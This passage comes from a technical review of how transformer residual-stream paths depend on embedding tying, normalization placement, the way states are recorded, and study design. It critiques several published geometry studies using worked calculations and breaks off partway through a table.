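| Untied input and tied | 0.420 | 0.525 | 0.507 |

The tied matrix is closer to the output matrix in both families. Fitting a map always produces some agreement, even between unrelated matrices. For two random matrices of OLMo-1B's size, the best rotation would give a cosine of about 0.17, so all the OLMo-1B figures are well above chance.

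The cause appears to be that the output role produces stronger gradients. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix in the first 1,000 steps came from its use in scoring tokens. When they multiplied the input gradients by five, the shared matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix after 10,000 steps was 0.222, compared with 0.216 in an unmodified run, and its similarity to the output matrix was 0.369, compared with 0.384. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are very small and come from only one run of each kind.

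The tuned lens gave a larger difference. Before the first block, the mismatch with the final prediction was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 in the untied one, and this gap narrowed gradually with depth. The gap was wider in the other pairs, with about 17 bits in GPT-Neo (tied) and 7 in Pythia (untied), and about 25 in Qwen3-4B (tied) and 12 in Qwen3-8B (untied). Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the first layers of tied models contribute less effectively to the residual stream.

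That conclusion is shakier than the matrix comparison. The figures at the input layer describe states before any block has processed them, so they can't measure what the first block contributes. The figures for GPT-Neo and Qwen3-4B are also too high to reflect what the states contain. A lens that ignored the state and gave every token the same probability would have a mismatch of at most 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and 17.2 bits for Qwen3, which has about 152,000. The translators for both models did worse than that, so they can't have converged.

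Tying may explain why. If Lopardo and colleagues also started the translators at the identity, the lens for a tied model would begin by predicting, with near certainty, that the current token will repeat. With token vectors of length 1 and 2,048 coordinates, the current token would score about 45 above an unrelated token, giving a mismatch of around 65 bits whenever the next token is different. An untied model's lens would begin close to an even guess. With the same number of training steps for both, the tied lens could end with a larger mismatch even if its model's states were equally informative. The OLMo-1B figures are below the even-guess limit, so they may be less affected, but training the translators to convergence would settle the question.

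The pairs differ in other ways too. Pythia has parallel blocks and GPT-Neo doesn't, and Qwen3-8B is twice the size of Qwen3-4B. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may make up for the early mismatch.

### The same choice in very small models

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained small six-layer OLMo-style models on the same data. Some differed only in whether the embeddings were tied or in where the normalization was placed. They measured the average cosine between the output vectors of different tokens and the effective rank of the output matrix as a percentage of its maximum. Model sizes exclude the embeddings.

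| Size | Design | Loss | Average cosine | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | pre-norm, untied | 6.68 | 0.91 | 49% |
| 4M | pre-norm, tied | 6.78 | 0.87 | 56% |
| 4M | "Post-LN", untied | 6.59 | 0.91 | 50% |
| 28M | pre-norm, untied | 4.97 | 0.79 | 74% |
| 28M | pre-norm, tied | 5.00 | 0.69 | 81% |
| 28M | "Post-LN", untied | 4.95 | 0.76 | 76% |
| 75M | pre-norm, untied | 4.62 | 0.66 | 85% |
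| 75M | pre-norm, tied | 4.59 | 0.56 | 88% |

In Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison, tying the embeddings spread out the output vectors more than moving the normalization did. They describe "Post-LN" only as normalization after attention and the MLP, which could mean either post-norm or the output-norm of OLMo 2, so the comparison is weak evidence about either placement.

The result can be reconciled with Guha's finding that models with crowded token vectors are nearly all tied. Guha compared tied matrices with untied *input* matrices, while Kulkarni and colleagues compared them with untied *output* matrices. Both findings are consistent with a tied matrix being more crowded than a separate input matrix and less crowded than a separate output matrix.

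None of these studies measured step lengths, angular steps or turning angles. Lopardo and colleagues studied matrices, gradients and readouts, while Guha studied only matrices. Kulkarni and colleagues also examined the last layer's states, which varied much less across their models than the output matrix did. Crowded output vectors didn't reliably come with crowded final states, so the shape of the matrix is a poor guide even to the end of the path, let alone its middle. The predictions about cancelling and early steps therefore still need a direct test. The two OLMo-1B models are public, so recording their paths would be an easy start, although their training data differ. A better-matched experiment needn't be confounded by unequal model quality, since *Leviathan* (2026) reports losses of 2.784 for a tied model and 2.801 for an untied one at the 400-million-parameter scale.

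### When tying looks like scale

Small models tie their embeddings more often because doing so saves a larger share of their parameters. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the two embedding matrices hold 73% of the parameters in Pythia-70M but only 9% in Pythia-2.8B. Qwen3 models have tied embeddings at sizes up to 4 billion parameters and untied embeddings from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 among the tied families and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 among the untied models.

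Guha summarized the crowding of each model's input vectors as the mean cosine between different tokens plus two standard deviations.

| Family | Tied models | Untied models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 0.25; 4B: 0.21 | 8B: 0.06; 32B: 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 0.28; 3B: 0.29 | 8B: 0.06; 70B: 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 270M: 0.42; 1B: 0.20; 12B: 0.09; 27B: 0.07 | – |

In Qwen3 and Llama, crowding drops sharply between the largest tied model and the smallest untied one. TinyLlama suggests that this drop comes from untying the embeddings rather than from crossing a size threshold. It has 1.1 billion parameters and as many coordinates as the tied 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, but it is untied, and its crowding value is 0.06. Size also matters, since crowding falls steadily as models grow in Gemma 3, where every model is tied.

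Path studies can have the same problem. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B differ in tying as well as size, so a difference in the first few steps of their paths could come from either. Comparing sizes within Pythia, which is always untied, or within Gemma 3 avoids this.

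## How can a comparison separate architecture from learning?

Two recorded paths can differ because of the software that saved them, even when the models compute the same thing. Researchers should rule this out before attributing a difference to architecture or learning.

### Does the last saved state include the final normalization?

Most researchers run open models through Transformers, a software library from Hugging Face. On request, the library returns a list with one state for the embeddings and one for each block. It also returns the last state separately. *Model outputs*, a page in the library's documentation, warns that the two copies of the last state may differ because some models normalize the separate copy. It doesn't list those models.

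In some models, including the library's versions of GPT-2 and T5, the last state in the list has also passed through the final normalization. A researcher who didn't know this could attribute the effect of the normalization to the last block.

Suppose a pre-norm model's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates and the state entering its last block has length 200. Each of the last two blocks writes an update of length 40 at right angles to the state it reads and to the other update. The table compares three versions of the last saved state.

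| Last saved state | Length | Last step | Angular step | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the last block | 204 | 40 | 11° | 90° |
| After RMSNorm, all gains 1 | 64 | 138 | 11° | 101° |
| After RMSNorm, half the gains 0.5 and half 1.5 | 72 | 141 | 29° | 101° |

With equal gains, the normalization more than triples the last step without affecting the angular step. Unequal gains also rotate the state, so even the cosine similarity changes suddenly without any block causing it. (The last row assumes the vectors are spread evenly over the coordinates.) *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) illustrates the size of the mismatch in three models that handle both text and images. States extracted after the final RMSNorm were 0.08 to 0.51 times as long as the states that normally occur at the layer where the experimenters inserted them.

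Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, found that in many open models the hidden state turns much more in the last layer than in the middle layers. They measured each layer's displacement as (1 − cosine)/2, and defined the jump rate as 100 times the increase in displacement from the second-last layer to the last. After the first fifth of training, the jump rate rose from 1.03 to 11.2 in Pythia-1B and from 6.06 to 11.9 in OLMo-1B.

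They define the last state as the one before the final normalization. If the saved states had included that normalization, the jump would also have grown during training. Gains start equal and become unequal as the model learns, so the rotation they cause starts at zero and increases. An untrained copy would show no jump, so the artifact would look like something the model had learned.

OLMo-1B makes this explanation unlikely, at least for that model. The first OLMo models use a LayerNorm without gains or offset, so their final normalization can rotate the state only by subtracting the mean. A jump rate of 11.9 requires a last-layer cosine of at most 0.76, or an angle of about 40°. For subtracting the mean to produce that angle alone, the mean would have to account for about 42% of the state's squared length. The highest average that Gupta and colleagues measured was about 4%, in GPT-2 XL.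 One of the other models that Shibata and colleagues tested jumped mainly in the second-last layer, which the final normalization doesn't affect. The jump therefore seems to be real in some models. Measuring its size reliably would require hooks, which are small functions that copy a module's output while the model runs.

For most models, a researcher can check whether the last saved state already includes the final normalization by multiplying that state by the output matrix. If the result matches the model's token scores, the state has been normalized, and a hook on the last block recovers the state from before the normalization. The test is worth repeating after a software update, because the code that saves the states can change. Hugging Face's guide to *model output tracing* describes how newer versions of its library collect states with hooks, a job that each model's own code used to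 do.

### Which states and tokens belong in the path?

Studies also differ in where the path starts. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik et al., 2024) left out the embedding state and began with the output of the first block, while *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (2026) included the embedding state as layer 0. Both papers report taking the last state before the final normalization, a detail many studies omit.

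The path can reasonably start at the embedding or after the first block, but the results aren't interchangeable. If the embedding has length 1 and the first block adds a perpendicular update of length 10, the first angular step is 84°. With eleven further steps of 15° each, the average angular step is 21° if the path includes the embedding and 15° if it doesn't. Models with short embeddings would appear to turn more, on average, only in studies that include the embedding.

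The choice of tokens also affects the comparison. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* recorded every position but reported results only for the last token of each prompt, which can attend to everything before it. Researchers who use many tokens should average the tokens' angles rather than their states, because a few very long states would dominate an average of states.

Lawson and colleagues subtracted the average state at each layer before computing cosines, in order to control for changes in length between layers. Cosines already ignore length, however. What the subtraction actually removes is the direction that all tokens share. If this shared part is the same in two successive layers and holds a fraction p of each state's squared length, and if the remaining parts are at right angles to it and have a cosine of c with each other, then

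raw cosine = p + (1 − p)c

In a model with p = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the raw cosine is 0.92. In a model with p = 0.3 and c = 0.8, it is 0.86. States therefore appear to change less in the first model, although the part that distinguishes one token from another changes far more there. Subtracting a separate average at every layer, however, also removes any movement that all the tokens make together, which is part of the path. It is best to report the cosine both with and without this subtraction.

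Differences in the number of blocks can also confound a comparison. Lawson and colleagues plotted their results against relative depth, the layer number divided by the total, and found that adjacent layers were more similar in larger models. But the larger models in a family usually have more blocks, and relative depth aligns the layers' positions without correcting for how much each block changes the state. Suppose that the first and last states have a cosine of 0.2 in two models, and that the blocks within each model rotate the state by equal angles in unrelated directions. The adjacent-layer cosine is then 0.76 with 6 blocks, as in Pythia-70M, and 0.94 with 24, as in Pythia-410M. Pythia-1B is larger than Pythia-410M but has only 16 blocks, so it could help separate the effect of depth from that of size.

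Comparing states at equal fractions of depth avoids the problem. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* recorded states at the start, the end and each quarter in between. But similar processing may not happen at the same fraction of depth in every model. Vigneaux and colleagues found that grammar was easiest to recover after almost the same number of blocks in GPT-2 and GPT-J, although GPT-J has more than twice as many blocks.

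### Why are raw lengths arbitrary?

Even a perfectly recorded length says little about what a model computes, because the same pre-norm function can have states of any overall size. Let hₙ be the state after n sublayers, so that

hₙ₊₁ = hₙ + Fₙ(Norm(hₙ))

Now multiply the initial state and the output of every sublayer by a positive constant c. If the state has become chₙ at some point, the next state is

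chₙ + cFₙ(Norm(chₙ)) = c[hₙ + Fₙ(Norm(hₙ))] = chₙ₊₁

The first equality holds because normalization removes the factor c from the sublayer's input. Since the initial state is ch₀, every later state is also c times the original. The final normalization also removes c, so the token scores are unchanged.

The researcher would multiply the embeddings, any position vectors, and the weights and biases that write to the residual stream by c. If the model ties its embeddings, the output matrix also grows by a factor of c, so the researcher would also have to divide the gains and offset of the final normalization by c.

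The equality is exact except for a small constant that normalization adds to the mean square to avoid division by zero. If this constant is 0.00001 and the state's coordinates have a root-mean-square size of 0.02, it shortens the normalized vector by 1.2%. After the state grows tenfold, the shortening is about 0.01%. The constant therefore matters only for very short states, which are most likely to occur at the start of the path.

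Rescaling the states by c multiplies state lengths, step lengths and path length by c, and variances by c². It divides the scale-dependent curvature that Manson uses by c. The angular step, the turning angle, the ratio of step length to state length, and the ratio of the last state's length to the first's don't change, so they are safer measures for comparing models.

The argument also applies to peri-norm models, where multiplying the output gains by c rescales the updates. In output-norm and post-norm models, the sublayers read the raw state, so the matrices that read it must also shrink by a factor of c. So in every layout, the overall scale is partly an arbitrary result of design choices or optimization.

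Ratios and angles are better evidence than raw length about the function a model computes, but raw length can still be evidence about how training arrived at that function. Two models that compute the same function at different scales won't respond identically to further training, because weight decay penalizes larger weights more and an optimizer step of a given size changes them proportionally less.

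### What can each type of study show?

Once a study controls for recording and scale, its result depends on how it varies the models. Researchers have used four main designs, each suited to a different question.

| Design | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Survey of released models | How common is the pattern among the models that people have built? |
| Untrained copies | What does the layout produce with random weights? |
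| Alteration of a trained model | How much do these particular weights depend on the design choice? |
| Matched training runs | What does training produce when one design choice changes? |

Surveys take little compute and include models far larger than any academic group could train, but the designs they compare differ in many ways at once. Task studies have the same problem as path studies. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to predict the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. Across different sizes, architectures and kinds of pretraining, the models learned one of two methods.

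In one method, the model combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so each layer can cover twice as many rearrangements as the one before. In the other, it first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then finds the exact order by combining rearrangements in a similar way.

GPT-2 and Pythia models differ in block layout, embeddings, position encoding, training text and tokenizer. If GPT-2 models tended to learn one method and Pythia models the other, we couldn't tell which of these differences was responsible, or even whether it was an architectural one.

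Chance is another possible cause. Li, Guo and Andreas found that the method a model learns is highly random. If each run had an even chance of learning either method, one GPT-2 run and one Pythia run would disagree half the time even if architecture had no effect. They also steered models toward one method by first training them on an intermediate task, so the same architecture can support both. They tested what the states encode and which states affect the answer, and two methods that differ in those respects may well produce different paths.

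An untrained copy has the same architecture as the trained model, so any difference between their paths must come from training. In the results of Kim and colleagues, this comparison shows that random weights don't produce the exponential growth of the state under pre-norm. However, it can't show whether training would have had the same effect in another layout. The copy also needs the original model's initialization, which isn't always the library's default.

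In the Pythia and OLMo models that Shibata and colleagues examined, the jump rate rose from each checkpoint they measured to the next. The rise shows that training affects the jump rate, but it could reflect better language modelling or simply the accumulation of weight updates.

### Why is altering a trained model a different experiment?

Changing the architecture of a trained model controls for its weights and training history, but those weights developed to work with the original architecture. *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (Liang, 2026) shows how misleading the result can be.

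Each MLP has one matrix that reads from the residual stream and another that writes to it. In the trained Qwen3-0.6B, Liang replaced the writing matrix with the transpose of the reading matrix, and the longest state grew to a length of about 600,000. Transformers can still work under this constraint if they learn with it. When Liang applied it from the start of training, models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters trained normally and stayed stable even without weight decay or at twice the learning rate.

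Liang also made the same kind of change to training checkpoints of a 600-million-parameter model. It caused no excess growth in early checkpoints, but did so in checkpoints taken after roughly 1.3 to 2 billion training tokens. The explosion in the finished model therefore depends on weights that matured without the constraint.

The same problem affects conversions of normalization placement. Liang argues that post-norm would contain the explosion, but gives the formula for peri-norm. In Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 blocks and 1,024 coordinates, this containment follows from arithmetic. With gains of 1, normalization gives each of the 56 updates (two per block) a length of 32, so together they can add at most 1,792 to the state's length, whatever the other weights are. This limit doesn't show what path Qwen3 would have learned if it had been trained as a peri-norm model.

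A true post-norm conversion would also change the angles. Suppose a late sublayer in a pre-norm model of this width reads a state of length 320 and writes a perpendicular update of length 40, which turns the state by 7°. After conversion to post-norm with gains of 1, the state has length 32. If the sublayer still writes about the same update, it turns the state by 51°. The larger turn would come from combining pre-norm updates with a post-norm state, though a researcher who measured this path might conclude that post-norm makes late layers more active. A model trained as post-norm could learn shorter updates.

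The parallel-block experiments follow the same pattern. Making four well-chosen blocks of Mistral-7B parallel doubled its perplexity, yet models trained with parallel blocks from the start did almost as well as sequential ones. Fine-tuning after the change, as Baroni and colleagues did when they removed LayerNorm from GPT-2, lets the weights adapt, but the model starts from a solution learned under the old design and may stay close to it.

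### Are equal settings a fair match?

Training two models that differ in a single design choice comes closest to isolating its effect. But if both models use the same learning rate, batch size and other settings, those settings may suit one design much better than the other.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how serious this problem is for pre-norm and post-norm by training models with randomly chosen settings and looking at the whole spread of results.

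| Model size | Pre-norm settings tried | Post-norm settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| 4M | 128 | 511 |
| 34M | 128 | 512 |
| 134M | 128 | 128 |

Near the best settings, the losses from a random search should follow a known mathematical curve. The pre-norm runs followed it readily, but the post-norm runs did so only among the very best results. As the models grew, pre-norm runs increasingly clustered around the best loss. Post-norm improved only slightly, and a second cluster of runs remained at a worse loss. A researcher who trains a post-norm model with settings copied from a pre-norm model could easily end up in that worse cluster and then measure the residual stream's path in a badly trained model.

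Small searches are risky for any layout. In the main experiments of Lourie and colleagues, 7.9% of random settings at 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, and 28.1% did at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include at least one such setting 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% of the time at the larger.

Pre-norm still scaled better across the sizes tested, even with the larger post-norm searches. When Lourie and colleagues fitted a separate limiting loss for each layout, their curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm at larger sizes, but with a shared limit pre-norm stayed ahead. They regard such long extrapolations as unreliable.

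Tuning each layout separately creates a new confounder, because the best pre-norm and post-norm models will probably have different learning rates. To address this, a researcher could run a large random search, measure the paths of all the good runs, and see how they vary with the learning rate within each layout. If the layouts still differ at similar learning rates and losses, tuning is a less likely explanation. Lourie and colleagues trained the kind of model collection this analysis needs, though they compared losses and task scores rather than paths.

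Their results also support using loss to measure model quality. On several tasks, pre-norm and post-norm models fell on the same line relating accuracy to loss, as long as they were trained on the same data. Models with equal loss can still have different paths, and a path comparison should detect those differences.

How the researcher equalizes the losses matters, though. Stopping the better model early equalizes them but leaves that model with fewer updates. Shibata and colleagues trained two 170-million-parameter Llama-style models on the same 100 billion tokens, using different batch sizes. The jump rate was 1.93 in the model trained for 20,000 updates and 7.24 in the one trained for 200,000. A difference in the number of updates could therefore look like an effect of layout.

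Another option is to choose finished runs with similar losses. This keeps the training length equal, but it may compare the luckiest post-norm runs with mediocre pre-norm ones. Since layout affects loss, matching on loss also removes any effect layout has on the path by changing how well the model learns. Researchers should report the comparison both with and without loss matching. If the results differ, model quality is probably part of the explanation.

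### A minimal design

A study could separate the main design choices by crossing four normalization placements (pre-norm, post-norm, peri-norm and output-norm) with sequential or parallel blocks and with tied or untied embeddings, which gives 16 designs. All could use RMSNorm, since the type of normalization seems to matter less than its placement. They would also share the same data, tokenizer, width, depth and number of updates.

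Crossing the choices makes better use of each run than changing one choice at a time. Five random seeds per design give 80 runs, 40 tied and 40 untied, and all of them help estimate the effect of tying. The same runs can show whether tying matters more under post-norm than under pre-norm, as the geometry suggests it might. Failed runs should stay in the report, because dropping them would make an unstable layout look better than it is.

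The comparison requires a manageable amount of compute. According to Lourie and colleagues, if the training data grows with the model, one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 1,024 runs with 34 million.

| Part of the study | Runs | Cost in 1B-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning at 34M: 64 settings for each of 12 designs | 768 | 0.75 |
| Tuning at 34M: 256 settings for each of 4 post-norm designs | 1,024 | 1.00 |
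| Final models at 134M: 16 designs, 5 seeds | 80 | 1.25 |
| Shuffled-token models at 134M: 4 placements, 5 seeds | 20 | 0.31 |

The total is about 3.3 such runs. Post-norm may need some more tuning at the larger size, because its sensitivity to settings decreases only slowly as models grow.

Each model also needs two baselines, its own untrained copy and the path expected from random updates. The models trained on shuffled tokens can learn which tokens are common but not how they depend on one another, so comparing against these models separates the effects of learning language from those of training in general. Their loss will be much higher, so they can't be part of the loss-matched comparison.

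The combination of results would then point to a cause.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The pattern appears in untrained and trained models, but only in some layouts | Layout |
| The pattern appears only after training, and only in some layouts | Learning that depends on layout |
| The pattern appears after training in every layout, including on shuffled tokens | Training in general |
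| The pattern appears after training in every layout, but only on ordinary text | Learning the structure of language |

Five seeds show how much the outcome varies under one training recipe, but they all share the same data, tokenizer and code. Other groups would have to repeat the study with their own recipes to support a claim about transformers in general. The 10 million tokens that Lawson and colleagues used give a precise average for each model, but measuring more text doesn't add independent models.

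Surveys should likewise treat the family, rather than the individual model, as the unit of replication. Suppose a survey covers 30 released models from five families, with six sizes in each, and models in the same family have a correlation of 0.8 on the measure. The standard correction for clustered samples divides 30 by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.8 = 5. The 30 models therefore provide about as much information as six independent ones, so the researcher should average within each family before comparing families.

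## Which reported universal regularities hold up?

Six studies report patterns in the residual stream that recur across trained models. None of them trained matched models that differ only in layout, and most of the models they sampled are pre-norm. A pattern counts as explained by layout if it follows from the layout's arithmetic or would also appear with random weights. It counts as learned within a layout if it appears only after training but the sampled layouts vary too little to show whether it holds in others. The remaining cases are undecided.

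### Do reasoning prompts take a more crooked path?

Pandey and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 five types of prompt, 30 of each, and measured the average turning angle. It was 41° to 48° for multi-step reasoning, depending on the model, 31° to 35° for analogies, and 15° to 18° for lexical variations such as "cat" and "a cat". They suggest that a larger angle reflects harder computation.

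All of these angles are far below the 90° that random updates produce under pre-norm, so even the reasoning paths are much straighter than a random walk. An explanation therefore has to account for why successive steps point in such similar directions, and why they are most similar on the lexical prompts.

Averaging over tokens may account for some of the straightness. Suppose every token's step has a shared part of length 1, which always points the same way, and a private part of length 2, which is unrelated to everything else. A single token's path then turns by 78° at each layer. Averaging partly cancels the private parts, so the mean path turns by 56° for 5 tokens and 38° for 15, the shortest and longest prompts used. If the reasoning prompts were longer, this effect would reduce the reported difference, but the paper doesn't give prompt lengths by type. It also uses the last content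 token, without averaging, for single-word concepts, so prompt type and recording method may vary together.

There is a more serious problem with the numbers. While a state moves in a straight line, the angle between the state and its direction of travel shrinks by exactly the angular step. A turn can enlarge that angle again by at most the turning angle. Since the angle can't start above 180° or end below zero,

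sum of angular steps ≤ 180° + sum of turning angles

GPT-2 Small has 12 steps and 11 turns. With the lexical prompts' average turn of 18°, the angular steps can add up to at most about 375°. That is an average of 31° per step, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.86. Pandey and colleagues report adjacent-layer similarities for GPT-2 from 0.35 to 0.85, and even the highest values in their three ranges give a total of about 500°. Both measurements can be right only if the lexical prompts had much higher similarities than the reported ranges. The reasoning prompts don't have this problem, because their limit is about 670°.

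The untrained control shows only that the task difference depends on trained weights, since turning angles in copies with random weights differed by less than 3° between prompt types. The paper doesn't give the turning angle itself for these copies, which would show whether they follow the 90° baseline. Another control, shuffling the order of the layers, can't show that the path was learned, because shuffling would disrupt any gradual path, including a random walk.

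The three phases in adjacent-layer similarity are better supported, since the random-weight copies lacked them. But Pandey and colleagues placed the phase boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth in every model, so the matching boundaries are not evidence of a regularity. The drop in the last phase may be partly an artifact. They took GPT-2's states from the Hugging Face library, which applies the final normalization before saving the last state, and this affects one of only two or three transitions in GPT-2's last phase. The first token could also produce the early and late drops, especially in averages over so few tokens.

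If the figures are sound, the phases are therefore learned in pre-norm models, but there is no good evidence that they reflect the structure of language. The link between turning and task difficulty will remain undecided until someone recomputes it token by token, using prompts of equal length.

### Rising similarity and speed in Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts passed 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B and followed the last token of each. They recorded its state before every attention and MLP sublayer, for 64 states in total. The cosine similarity between successive states rose with depth. The distance between them was roughly constant in the early layers and increased later, most steeply in the last third of the model. MLP updates moved the state further than attention updates did.

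Rising similarity alone is weak evidence of learning, because random pre-norm updates also produce it as the norm of the residual state grows. The trained curve may well differ in shape from the random one, but the study has no untrained copy of the model to compare it with.

Random updates of equal length would keep the speed constant, so they don't explain why it rises. The matched experiments of Kim and colleagues support this conclusion, because pre-norm states grew much faster with depth after training than before it. Similarity and speed both rise in Llama, so the state must grow faster than the part of the updates perpendicular to it.

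Fernando and Guitchounts were struck by the continuity of individual coordinates. Across passages, the correlation between a coordinate's value in one state and in the next was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. They consider this unexpected because nothing in the architecture favours one set of axes over another. But addition preserves coordinates in any set of axes. If an update is unrelated to the state and varies q times as much across passages, the correlation is

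r = 1/√(1 + q²)

A correlation of 0.8 only requires q to be 0.75. Under random pre-norm updates, the correlation would rise with depth just as the cosine does.

They also plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change over depth. The curves looped around an average of 10.74 times, compared with about zero when the order of the layers was shuffled, and the paper likens the loops to unstable periodic orbits. However, any quantity plotted against its own slope tends to circle clockwise, because its value rises while the slope is positive and falls while the slope is negative. A random walk does this too. If its increments are independent, normally distributed and equal in spread, and the slope at each point comes from the neighbours on both sides, the curve turns by an average of π/(2√2) radians at a time. A path of 64 states has 62 such turns, so the expected number of loops is

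62 × π/(2√2) ÷ 2π = 62/(4√2) ≈ 11.0

Updates that carry no information would produce almost exactly the observed number. Shuffling the layers breaks the link between value and slope, so it removes the loops even from a random walk. A fairer control would keep the layer order and replace the updates with random ones.

The only evidence from a second layout is a remark, without data, that preliminary analysis of Gemma 2 gave similar results. Gemma 2 is peri-norm, so its output gains largely set the length of each update, and a rising speed would mean that training had made the gains larger in later layers. Rising similarity would be less informative, because random updates would also produce it under peri-norm.

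### Does normalization keep states in a thin shell?

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, examined 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. In high dimensions, random vectors have nearly equal lengths, so they lie in a thin shell around the origin. Guda argues that residual stream states should also lie in a thin shell, because every layer's normalization constrains their length, and reports that they do in all 18 models. If lengths barely vary, a model must express differences between inputs through direction.

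The stated cause doesn't fit pre-norm, which is the usual layout in all these families except the newer Gemma models. In x + F(Norm(x)), only the sublayer's input is normalized. With a state of (300, 400) and gains of 1, the sublayer receives (0.85, 1.13), but its update is added to the original (300, 400), which still has length 500.

A thin shell can still exist at any one depth because the states have many dimensions. If a state has d independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean zero and equal variance, the standard deviation of its length is about 1/√(2d) of the average length. For 4,096 coordinates this is 1.1%. The calculation involves no normalization, and the shell can have a different radius at every layer. When the variation is concentrated in fewer directions, the effective number of directions k replaces d. The spread is then 6.5% for k = 117 and 22% for k = 10. Tokens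 with massive activations lie far outside the shell in either case.

Pre-norm does support part of Guda's conclusion, but for a different reason. Each sublayer receives the state rescaled to a standard size, so it can respond only to the state's direction. Length still matters when the update is added, because the same update turns a short state more than a long one. Two states of different lengths that point the same way and receive the same update can therefore end up pointing in different directions.

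The post-norm architecture would itself produce a shell, because it fixes the length of every state apart from the effect of the gains. For pre-norm models, we can't tell whether training has anything to do with the shell without checking whether the observed spread in length is narrower or wider than in untrained copies.

### A common region for trained models

The study by Song and colleagues avoids several of these problems. It describes how a model represents a document at each layer with two numbers. Let δ be the difference between the average state of the document's tokens and the average state in 95 other documents, and let C be the covariance matrix of the token states within the document. The two numbers are

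u = ‖δ‖² / √(tr C²) and d_C = (tr C)² / tr C²

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. u measures how easy the document is to tell apart from others, and d_C is the effective number of directions in which its tokens vary. Neither changes if every state in the model becomes ten times as long. Song and colleagues also left out the embeddings, the last block, the first 16 tokens and any token whose state is more than eight times as long as the median. These exclusions should keep the final normalization and attention sinks from distorting the result much.

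Eight trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters each processed 96 books, papers and government reports. In all eight, u rose quickly in the early layers and slowly afterwards, while d_C changed little. The later halves of the paths settled near u = 1.08 and d_C = 117. The spread between models is expressed in dex, where one dex is a factor of ten.

| Group | Spread | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
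| 8 trained models | 0.085 dex | 1.2 |
| 24 untrained runs, all block parameters random, scale 1 | 0.28 dex | 1.9 |
| 24 untrained runs, all block parameters random, scale 0.02 | 1.25 dex | 18 |
| 24 untrained runs, gains fixed at 1, scale 0.02 | 1.38 dex | 24 |

The untrained runs used the same eight architectures, so sharing a layout isn't enough to make models agree. These runs are the best control in any of the six studies, but they probably exaggerate the contrast. A given scale, meaning the standard deviation of the random weights, has a stronger effect in a wider model, because a square random matrix multiplies the length of a typical vector by about the scale times √d, where d is the model's width. At a scale of 0.02, that factor is 0.8 in the narrowest model and 1.4 in the widest. When the gains are fixed at 1, runs switch from collapse to noise at scales between 0.014 and 0.04,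 so the last group in the table is in the range where small differences in width could matter most. The untrained runs also kept each model's trained embeddings, whose lengths may differ. Adjusting the scale for width and embedding length would give a fairer comparison.

In the untrained runs, movement per layer shrank roughly as 1/t, where t is the layer number. This does look like an effect of layout. Under pre-norm, random updates of equal size would produce this pattern, because the update at layer t makes up about 1/t of the state's variance. In the trained models, the movement stopped shrinking in the deeper layers.

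The eight models come from Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Mistral, Falcon3 and Granite, and five of them are Qwen models. Song and colleagues don't state where these models normalize, but all five families are usually described as pre-norm with RMSNorm and serial blocks. The sample therefore shows that models from different developers end up close together, but it doesn't test whether models with different layouts would too.

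A ninth model, Pythia-1.4B, which has parallel blocks and LayerNorm, finished training at u = 0.63 and d_C = 27. That is 0.68 dex from the common point, eight times the spread among the other models. The typical position of its checkpoints from step 6,000 onward was u = 1.06 and d_C = 79, which is 0.17 dex from the common point. Pythia read only the first 2,048 tokens of each document, compared with 16,384 for the other models, but its input length and layout were the same at all of these checkpoints. Its final position therefore seems to owe more to the last part of its training than to either of them.

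Being in the region also doesn't prove that a model is trained, since 89% of Pythia's deeper states were already there at step 0 with its original initialization. Song and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether paths stay in the region, as they do in trained models, or only pass through, as the untrained path did. The pull that keeps trained paths there is weak. Differences between nearby paths shrink by about 1% per layer, or 28% over 30 layers.

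So the agreement among pre-norm models is learned. Running OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 through the same public code would be an easy first test of whether it extends beyond pre-norm models.

### Is the mid-depth compression about the prompt or its first token?

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* reports that a multiple-choice prompt is spread over many directions in the early layers, collapses into a few in the middle, and spreads out again near the end. The measure is the effective rank of the covariance between token positions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variance along each principal direction, it equals

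exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

which is k when the variance is divided equally among k directions. The study covers 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families on 12 benchmarks, for a total of 19,880 combinations of prompt and model. These families include both serial and parallel blocks, and both LayerNorm and RMSNorm, but they are all usually described as pre-norm.

How often the minimum falls between the first and last layer depends on how the analyst processes the states.

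| Measure | Minimum between the ends | Average later rise |
|---|---|---|
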